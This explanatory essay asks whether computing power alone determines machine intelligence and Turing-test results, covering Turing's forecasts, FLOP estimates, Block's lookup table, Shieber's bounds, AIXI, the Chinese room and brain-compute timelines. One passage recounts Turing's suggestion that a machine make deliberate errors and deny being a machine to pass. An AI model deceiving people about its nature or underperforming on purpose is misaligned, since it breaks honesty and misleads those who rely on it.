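# Whether computing power alone determines machine intelligence and the results of imitation tests

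## What the question asks and how computing power is measured

Since before the field of artificial intelligence (AI) had a name, people have asked whether more computing power makes a machine more intelligent. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how much computing power a machine would need to pass for a person in conversation. The paper also describes what is now called the Turing test.

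Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and tries to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that is now usual, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also uses, the hidden players are a person and a machine, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Typing prevents the interrogator from judging the players by their voices or looks. The questions can be about anything, from sonnets to chess.

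Turing forecast that in about fifty years (around 2000), people would be able to programme computers to play this game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. The computers would have a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits, which he reckoned was half that of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing gave these figures as part of his forecast and set no fixed length or pass mark for the test itself. On BBC radio in 1952, he said it would take 100 years or more for a computer to succeed with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

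An ordinary computer would need only enough storage, enough speed and a suitable programme to play the imitation game, because digital computers are universal: any one of them, given enough storage and time, can carry out any calculation that another can. Turing expected little trouble from storage. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 binary digits, but he considered 10^7 practicable with existing techniques. He thought speed was probably already sufficient, since parts of existing machines ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He saw the remaining problem as "mainly one of programming". Turing wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. That would produce about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, which suggests that he pictured hand-written instructions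 filling the whole store.

Turing sounded less at ease about storage in a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island with too little paper. He regarded the shortage of paper as a technical or financial problem, and not knowing what to write as the deeper one.

Computer memory reached the size Turing had forecast roughly on time. Scientific American's *Electric Thoughts?* reports that the average new PC in 2006 could hold 125 million items in memory. If an item is a byte of eight binary digits, that is exactly Turing's figure of 10^9. Yet no computer of the time could pass his test, and by the end of the century the entrants to the Loebner Prize, an annual contest built around the test, had fallen far short of the performance he forecast. Language models have since passed versions of the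 test.

Turing did not much like the plan of having sixty workers write the programme. He suggested writing a simple programme, something like a child's mind, and then teaching it. Modern AI takes a broadly similar approach, which blurs his division between the machine and its programme. Engineers still write the learning procedure, but a computer determines most of the finished system's behaviour through an enormous calculation over examples. Computing power is now used to produce the programme as well as to run it, so Turing's view that the problem is "mainly one of programming" no longer settles how much the hardware matters.

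### Language models in brief

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text a user supplies is the prompt. The model contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths and some similar numbers are the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across all the training text.

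The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train models in stages. Pre-training comes first and takes the most computation. The model learns to predict each token in a body of text, often trillions of tokens long, from the ones before it. This produces a base model, which will continue a list of questions with more questions as readily as with answers. Post-training then turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which most people know as a chat assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that human raters prefer or that a checker can verify, as in mathematics and code. A base model and an assistant built from it can share nearly all of their training computation and still converse very differently.

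### Counting the calculation

Computing power is called "compute" in the field, and people use the word loosely for chips, whole data centres or the speed of a processor. When asking what computing power can achieve, the useful meaning is the amount of calculation a machine performs. This is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The statistics site Our World in Data defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware rather than the total calculation performed, so a slow chip that runs for a year can complete more FLOP than a fast one that runs for a day.

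Training compute is all the calculation that goes into building a model before anyone uses it. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives two main ways to work it out. One starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved in practice. For example, the image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes that the run achieved 30 per cent of the peak, and at 86,400 seconds a day the total comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of the peak because memory and network links cannot deliver data to the chips fast enough.

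The other way starts from the model. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is counted each time the model trains on it. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, tabulates such calculations. One of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has the same number of parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. One V100 running at 30 per cent of its peak would need about six hundred years to train the Llama model. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according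 to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which is over a hundred times the Llama model's total.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce its answers. Inference has no backward pass, so the rule becomes 2 × parameters × tokens, counting tokens in both the prompt and the reply. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) uses this standard form. For the Llama model, processing a thousand tokens takes 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP, about one 45-billionth of its training compute. But inference compute can grow greatly without any change to the parameters. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. If those steps increase the total from a thousand tokens to twenty thousand, the answer takes twenty times the compute.

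Outsiders often have to guess how much compute was used to train the leading commercial models. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval for each of its estimates. Even the confident estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the speculative ones by a factor of about 31. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in the speculative group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time. Outsiders therefore usually cannot check a claim that the gap between two closed models exists because one had twice the compute.

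### What "determines" could mean

The statement that compute determines intelligence can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The claim that computing power determines intelligence can mean that compute is necessary, so that no machine reaches a given level of ability with less than a certain amount. A single system that reached that level with less would refute the figure. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on training compute as a basis for regulation, better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given performance. A minimum estimated from past models therefore holds only for the methods used to build them, and showing that no future method could need less would take a mathematical argument. The minimum also depends on which training is counted. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of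 a large "teacher" model. This takes little compute if only the student's training counts, but a great deal if the teacher's counts too.

The claim can also mean that compute is sufficient, so that enough of it produces the ability regardless of what else goes into the machine. A single machine that has the specified compute but lacks the ability is a counterexample. If the specification is storage of 10^9 binary digits, an office PC from 2006 is such a machine. This refutation is rather easy, though, since nobody thinks that idle hardware is intelligent. A version more worth testing is that enough compute makes up for crude methods or mediocre data. Pairs of systems with equal compute but clearly unequal ability would be evidence against this version, while a simple method that kept overtaking more sophisticated ones whenever it got more compute would be evidence for it. Failure at one scale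 cannot fully settle the question, because a defender can always argue that a larger machine would succeed.

The most modest meaning is that more compute brings a gain when all else is fixed. Testing this requires comparing models that share a design, training method and kind of data but differ in compute. The evidence for this claim is fairly good. Epoch AI reports that compute predicts improvements in benchmark scores within one family of models. Across models with different designs and data, it predicts them less well, though the correlation remains. Even a controlled comparison can't change compute alone, because by the formula above, a developer can spend more training compute on a given design only by adding parameters or processing more tokens, whether new or repeated.

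One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, wheat needs water, and more water on a dry field produces more wheat, but water alone produces none. In 1950, Turing thought that the imitation game required more storage than existing machines had, that no amount of hardware would be enough without the right programme, and that extra speed was probably unnecessary.

### Ability, reasoning and imitation

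Intelligence, in the sense of general ability, is whatever a machine's results on many different tasks have in common. Researchers estimate it from benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks for comparing systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one scale. A single score can hide uneven abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the same model can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

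A reasoning test is narrower and consists of problems in mathematics, logic or science whose answers can be marked right or wrong. If the questions appear in a model's training data, its score may rise without the model becoming any more capable.

A machine does well in an imitation test by passing for human, so a correct answer can count against it. Turing recognized that an interrogator could identify a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, and he proposed that it make mistakes on purpose. In his sample exchange, the hidden player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is a hundred too low. A machine that refused to lie would also lose, however able it was, as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, this is why Turing treated success in the game as good grounds for calling a machine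 intelligent, but did not treat failure as proof that it wasn't.

A gain in hardware speed therefore affects test results only indirectly. Suppose a new chip has ten times the peak FLOP/s of the old one. If memory and network links have not kept pace, usable compute might be only five times as great. The developer can use it for training or inference, or to finish the same work sooner. In training, it allows more parameters and more tokens, but the resulting gain in general ability depends on the algorithm and the supply of good data. Greater ability may then raise a reasoning score sharply, or hardly at all if the old model already got nearly everything right. The score also depends on how much compute the model uses during the test. In an imitation test, the instructions in the prompt, the length of the conversation and the skill of the judge affect the result too.

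## Whether unlimited computing power would be enough in principle

The claim that enough computing power produces intelligence, whatever else goes into the machine, is easiest to examine by supposing that a developer has unlimited speed and memory. In principle, this developer could build a machine that passes Turing's imitation game without any theory of how people think. But the known ways of doing this would need more computing resources than the observable universe could supply, and philosophers disagree about whether the machine would be intelligent.

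### What a faster machine can compute

Turing relied in 1950 on universality, which holds because one computer can imitate another. The imitating machine stores the other machine's rules and current state, works out the next state, and repeats. It may need hundreds of its own steps for each step it imitates, but it gets the same answers. Extra speed therefore shortens the wait without expanding what a computer can work out. A job that takes a fast computer one day takes a machine a thousand times slower about two years and nine months.

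A machine that runs out of memory has to stop. Maguire, Moser and Maguire point out in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* that the theoretical Turing machine has an endless tape, while every physical computer has finite memory. A real computer is therefore universal only as long as someone keeps adding storage.

No computer, however fast, can solve every problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can work out, for all programs, whether they will eventually stop. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from a related theorem of Kurt Gödel's that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no program can. If they were right, no amount of computing power would reproduce a human mind. Turing had already pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. The argument also has little force against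 a machine in an imitation test, because a conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, and a big enough machine could store them all.

### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does this, to refute the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

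Block starts with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number of strings is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at limited speed. A very large team of programmers picks out the strings in which everything one party says makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

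The machine would pass any one-hour test, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters thought of the moves.

The obvious objection is that such a machine would be too large to build. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a more economical version, a branching tree with one stored reply to each thing the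 judge might say. The number of branches then depends only on the judge's fifty sentences, so on the same figures the tree has about 10^750. That is still far too many to build, but Block only needs the machine to be conceivable, because he is attacking a definition and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

With enough storage, Block's machine could therefore pass the test while doing hardly any calculation beyond looking things up. If Block is right, that storage still wouldn't be enough to make it intelligent.

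The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the machine is so obviously stupid. He asks where the table came from, and supposes that someone had an ordinary program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could work out the program's reply to every possible conversation in advance and store the results, much as programmers store the answers to a slow calculation to save time. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the optimised version with them too.

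This weakens Block's appeal to the programmers, since no person has to think up the replies. Block had already given a partial answer, that even a table produced by cosmic accident would be unintelligent because it processes information in such an elementary way. The two seem to differ over whether the work of filling the table counts towards the intelligence of the finished machine. If it does, the machine is not an example of intelligent behaviour without thought, because filling the table involved running a model of a mind through some 10^750 conversations.

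### How much conversation the universe could store

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore cannot logically guarantee intelligence. He then asks what passing would show about a machine that has to fit inside the universe.

Shieber's argument begins with the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of something by asking random questions, with a small and calculable chance of error. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the board is probably at least half red. He counts a machine as having a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If a judge draws k conversations at random, the probability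 that a machine without that capacity would reply sensibly in more than three-quarters of them is below e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

Because the judge chose the sampled conversations at random, a machine that relies on memorisation must have stored a large share of all possible conversations, which takes far more space than storing the sample alone. The number of possible conversations doubles with each extra bit of length, so the machine needs roughly 2^n bits of storage for conversations of n bits. A store of S bits is therefore full when n reaches log2(S).

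Shieber then estimates the largest possible S. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, the scale below which any attempt to store information would create a black hole. This comes to 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect a given place has a volume of at most about 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most about 10^184 bits. He rounds this up to 10^200.

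The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 664. Written English carries only about one bit of information per character, or about five bits per word, because each letter is fairly predictable from those before it. A table that filled the universe would therefore run out after about 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk at 200 words a minute.

Large errors in the physics hardly matter, because the length of the conversation grows only with the logarithm of the storage. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the table would cover about 800 words, or four minutes. More recent physics gives a lower total, about 10^120 bits, because it limits the information in a region by the region's surface area. The same limit counts against Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might allow his machine's tapes to fit in a space the size of a human head.

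A later calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for the time signals take to travel, since a machine can't use memory that is too far away to reach before it has to answer. This cuts the limit from about 37 seconds to 27. A store one mile in radius that held a terabit (10^12 bits) in each cubic centimetre would be enough for 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about nineteen words.

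The bound is convincing for a pure table and a judge who might say anything. Real judges tend to ask about jobs and the weather, so a table of likely conversations would pass for longer than Shieber's calculation suggests. Block also imagined a hybrid that combined a modest number of stored trees with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out keywords and turned users' statements back into questions. The calculation doesn't rule out such a hybrid.

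A finite test also cannot show for certain what is inside the machine. Maguire and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose an observer asks a system finitely many questions and correctly concludes that it can solve some problem. Another system could give the same answers to those questions but a wrong answer to one the observer never asked. The observer would wrongly accept that system too. Confidence therefore has to rest on probability, as it does in Shieber's argument.

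The same arithmetic applies to language models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes up about 1.3 × 10^11 bits at 16 bits per parameter. A table of that size could cover every possible conversation only up to about seven words, so the model isn't looking up its replies to longer conversations in a complete table.

### Why exponential cost matters

Maguire and colleagues quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that a huge lookup table could, in principle, simulate any person. Aaronson concludes that people who think no computer could pass the test have to base their argument on the resources required, because the lookup table shows that the task is computable. They can still object separately that a machine might behave exactly like a person and lack a mind.

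Aaronson holds that the philosophically important gap is between computing requirements that grow exponentially with a problem's size and those that grow polynomially, or only as a fixed power of that size. At five bits a word, every extra word makes the complete table 32 times larger. If a program's requirements grew with the square of the conversation's length, doubling the length would only quadruple them. We learn little about the problem itself from a twofold difference between two methods, since a new chip could remove it. The distinction between finite and infinite is too coarse, because a practical program and the table that nobody could build are both finite. The exponential gap remains when hardware changes, and it still separates usable methods from unusable ones.

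Language models are strong evidence against the sceptical conjecture that every program able to pass must be about as wasteful as the table, at least for conversations of the length that people have tested. They have passed versions of the test on hardware that fits in a building. Their small size also matters to Block's argument. A complete table needs no general principles because it has a separate entry for every case. A program that covers the same cases in a tiny fraction of the space has to exploit regularities in language and the world, which looks more like what people usually mean by intelligence, though how much more is open to dispute.

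The sceptic could make the weaker conjecture that a compact program exists but finding it takes an exponential amount of compute. This is true of the most straightforward way of finding it.

### Searching through every program

A program is a string of binary digits, so a computer can list every program in order of length and try each in turn. Some programs never stop, so a search that waited for each one to finish would get stuck on the first of these. In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin avoided this problem with a search that runs all the programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a share of 2^(−l) of the available time. A ten-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a twenty-bit program about a millionth.

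Suppose program q, with length l(q), solves the problem in time T(q), and that checking its answer takes time T_v. The blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* gives the total cost of the search as:

search time ≈ 2^l(q) × (T(q) + T_v)

The search requires no knowledge of how q works. For a given q, the factor 2^l(q) does not grow with the size of the problem, so in theoretical terms the search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, although that factor is enormous.

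In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2003) extends the idea from single problems to an agent that acts, observes the results and receives rewards. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. No computer, however fast, can run it exactly, because the calculation never finishes.

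Hutter therefore defines a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, an earlier paper on the theory, describes the procedure. Before it starts, the agent searches all proofs up to a chosen length for those showing that a particular program never overestimates the reward it will obtain. At each step it runs the programs that have such a proof and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each action takes computing time on the order of t × 2^l, and the initial proof search adds a similar exponential amount. By Hutter's measure, AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits of time and length.

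Given unlimited computing power and a rule for scoring results, a short search program can find any program that scores well, including one far more complicated than anything the programmer could have written.

A target program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long and would fit in a single text message, but there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, strings of that length. A computer that tested 10^18 of them every second could need about 10^265 times the age of the universe to find the target. If each test took just one operation, the compute used in the largest training runs would be enough to test all programs of about 86 bits, or eleven characters. Hardware a thousand times faster would add ten bits.

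A program that converses like a person is probably much longer than 1,000 bits, because it has to contain many facts. If the search could also use a large body of human writing, it could look for a shorter program that learns those facts from the text. Success would then depend on the text as well as on computing power.

Even with unlimited computing power, finding a usable scoring rule is a problem. Hutter remarks that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, since the rules define winning, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard to state precisely. In Turing's game, a human judge's verdict serves as a kind of scoring rule, but human judges cannot conduct 2^1000 five-minute interviews. An automatic judge would have to recognise human conversation about as well as a person does, and someone would first have to build it or train it on examples.

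Training a language model avoids the exponential search because it makes each adjustment in a direction that should reduce the error. A blind search over the Llama model's 1.3 × 10^11 bits would have to consider 2^(1.3 × 10^11) candidates, while Meta's training run took less than 10^24 FLOP. Unlike an exhaustive search, training doesn't guarantee the best possible parameters, but it finds good ones at a cost a company can pay.

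### Whether a slow mind is still a mind

Universality implies that a person with a pencil could run any of these programs. The philosopher John Searle built his best-known argument on this in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a computer program to respond to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. His replies persuade the people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program may make a computer appear to understand language but cannot make it understand.

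If Searle is right, no amount of computing power is enough for understanding, because a faster machine only follows the same kind of rules more quickly. His argument does not limit how well a machine can do in a test, since he assumes that the Chinese room's answers are good. Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, work entirely in his head and still understand no Chinese. The critics can reply that the system would then be inside him, but that this would not make him the part that understands.

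The story also leaves out how slow the room would be. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 500 years to process a single token with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some philosophers suspect that picturing a man shuffling a few cards is part of why people find it obvious that the room understands nothing.

Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point in 1990 with an analogy to light. A man who waves a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark because visible light oscillates about 5 × 10^14 times a second, far faster than anyone can wave a magnet. Someone in the room might wrongly conclude that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands thought that people's intuitions about the Chinese room could mislead them in the same way. Searle replied that the cases differ because waves produce light through their physical effects,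 whereas symbols have no such effects merely by being symbols. Even if he is right, the magnet example shows that failing to notice something in a very slow version of a process is poor evidence that a fast version would lack it.

Daniel Dennett treated speed as part of intelligence. On his view, an animal that works out how to escape a predator too late to get away is not intelligent in any useful sense, and neither is a machine that cannot keep up with its surroundings. Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking. One way to support Maudlin is to imagine slowing a person and everything around them by the same factor. Each thought would still come in time for the event it concerned, and it is hard to see what the person would have lost.

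Both views can be right, because speed probably doesn't determine whether a process counts as thinking, but it does affect what the thinker can achieve in the time a test allows. In Turing's game, the machine must reply at roughly human speed. A reply that takes 500 years fails, and so may one that comes too quickly. McDermott notes that even the lookup table would have to store a delay with each reply, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A machine that can already reply at a human pace could benefit from extra speed only by doing more calculation before it answers.

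### The sense of sufficiency that survives

Computing power is enough in principle if the test has limited length, a machine can apply the scoring rule, and time and memory are unlimited. Under those conditions, a short search program will eventually find a program that passes. Block's objection is weaker against that program than against his own machine, because Levin's search method favours short programs and would normally reach a compact conversational program long before a table of 10^750 branches. For those who accept Searle's objection, it would still apply to the compact program.

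This guarantee has very little bearing on machines that anyone could build, because it depends on trying exponentially many candidates. Even a millionfold increase in computing power extends the search by only about twenty bits. With any realistic amount of compute, success depends on a method that avoids most of the search, and the theory doesn't establish how much compute such a method needs.

Block mentions that a computer could, without a table or a search, simulate a particular person's neurons to work out what that person would do from moment to moment. Two hours of conversation would take about twice as much computation as one, so the computation needed would not grow exponentially. Block suggested that even this machine might not be intelligent, although Shieber reports that Block later thought the claim went too far. A faster computer would not supply the knowledge needed for the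 simulation, which includes an adequate theory of how neurons work and a record of the state of every neuron in that person's brain.

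## Forecasts based on matching computers to the brain

Nobody knows enough to simulate a particular person's brain, but forecasters have put the brain to a less demanding use, as evidence of how much hardware a machine of human ability would need. They estimate how many operations a second would do the brain's work, extend the trend in computing power until it reaches that number, and read off the year:

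years to wait = doubling time × log2(operations needed ÷ operations available now)

Because computing power is assumed to grow exponentially, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only 3.3 doublings, or five years if computing power doubles every 18 months. Rough numbers can therefore give a fairly definite date for when hardware will match the brain. The forecaster still has to argue that intelligence will arrive at about the same time, and most of the dispute is about that step.

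### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million fibres lead out of the retina, and he treated each as signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he calculated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

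Moravec checked this estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue's special chips therefore matched a computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction and a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

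Moravec reasoned that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer just to imitate one person, so the important date was when 10^14 instructions per second would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. AI programs in 1998 typically had 500 million instructions per second available, 17.6 doublings short of 10^14. If computing power doubled every year, as it seemed to be doing in the late 1990s, it would reach that level in about 2016. It would get there in 2024 if each doubling took 18 months, and in 2033 if each took two years.

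Moravec also used hardware to explain why AI had disappointed people. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions per second, because their budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. Chess was an exception. Manufacturers lent their best machines to run chess programs for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily.

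The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, suspected that these examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because processing power seemed to limit progress on them, and had chosen problems limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines might not help much. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec calculated that a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers on the same total budget would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in time. So even Moravec did not think hardware was sufficient, though he thought it was what held the field back in the 1990s.

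### Counting synapses instead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and calculated an upper one from the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, for roughly 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12. Bostrom projected that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, and that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access. He offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for the software, by which time neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them.

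Different ways of counting gave very different answers. Anders Sandberg, who also commented on Moravec's paper, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling Moravec's retina figure by neurons instead of volume would give 10^12 to 10^13. Sandberg's own count of signals between groups of cells in the cortex came to 10^16. Moravec preferred volume to neurons because evolution could as easily have built two small neurons as one large one. He thought counting signals measured the brain's activity rather than its useful results.

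The most thorough estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than thirty experts. He relied most on a count like Bostrom's, but assumed that neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second. Synapses would then receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in total. If the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to compute, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 per cent.

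He put less trust in estimates based on the retina. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he notes that the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, which Moravec's edge detectors did not do. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully would give an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but those networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

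Carlsmith compares his task to studying an old bridge to find out whether you have enough bricks for a new one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. His range therefore estimates what would suffice with good software and doesn't set a minimum. It also covers only arithmetic and assumes that memory and data links can keep up. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead compares brains and computers by communication, measured as the number of connections a system can follow per second. It estimates the brain's rate at up to about ten times that of the supercomputers of the time.

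Carlsmith gave no date. By the older method, the date had already passed, because in 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above the top of his range. He warned that this did not mean AI systems as capable as the brain would arrive soon, since someone would still have to create them.

### Kurzweil's date and the bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that in 2023, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021). His best-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor disagreed, and the two made a bet with stakes of $20,000 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*). The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. The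 Long Now Foundation administers the bet (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*).

Each session of the bet's test has at least three trials, in which the judges conduct interviews and then vote. A machine that passes another version of the test doesn't settle the bet.

The bet was still open in late 2025. Matthew Barnett (2020) posted *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave a machine an 85 per cent chance of passing in October 2025. Traders in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60 per cent chance in July 2025. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the date but not necessarily about the computing power needed, since the winning machine might use far more or far less than 2 × 10^16 operations per second.

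### From running a mind to training one

All these brain figures estimate the computing power needed to run a mind that is already trained, but training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he imagined big computers at a factory learning from large data sets and the results being copied into cheap robots.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, her method uses six guesses, or "biological anchors", for how much compute the training would require with 2020 algorithms.

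| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
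| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. Cotra kept the last 10 per cent of the probability for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Adjustments to the biological figures often affect the estimates more than the figures themselves. For example, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP, but Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher. Cotra set it higher because engineered systems are usually less efficient than natural ones, and because a much lower figure would have implied that models of the time already had a good chance of being transformative.

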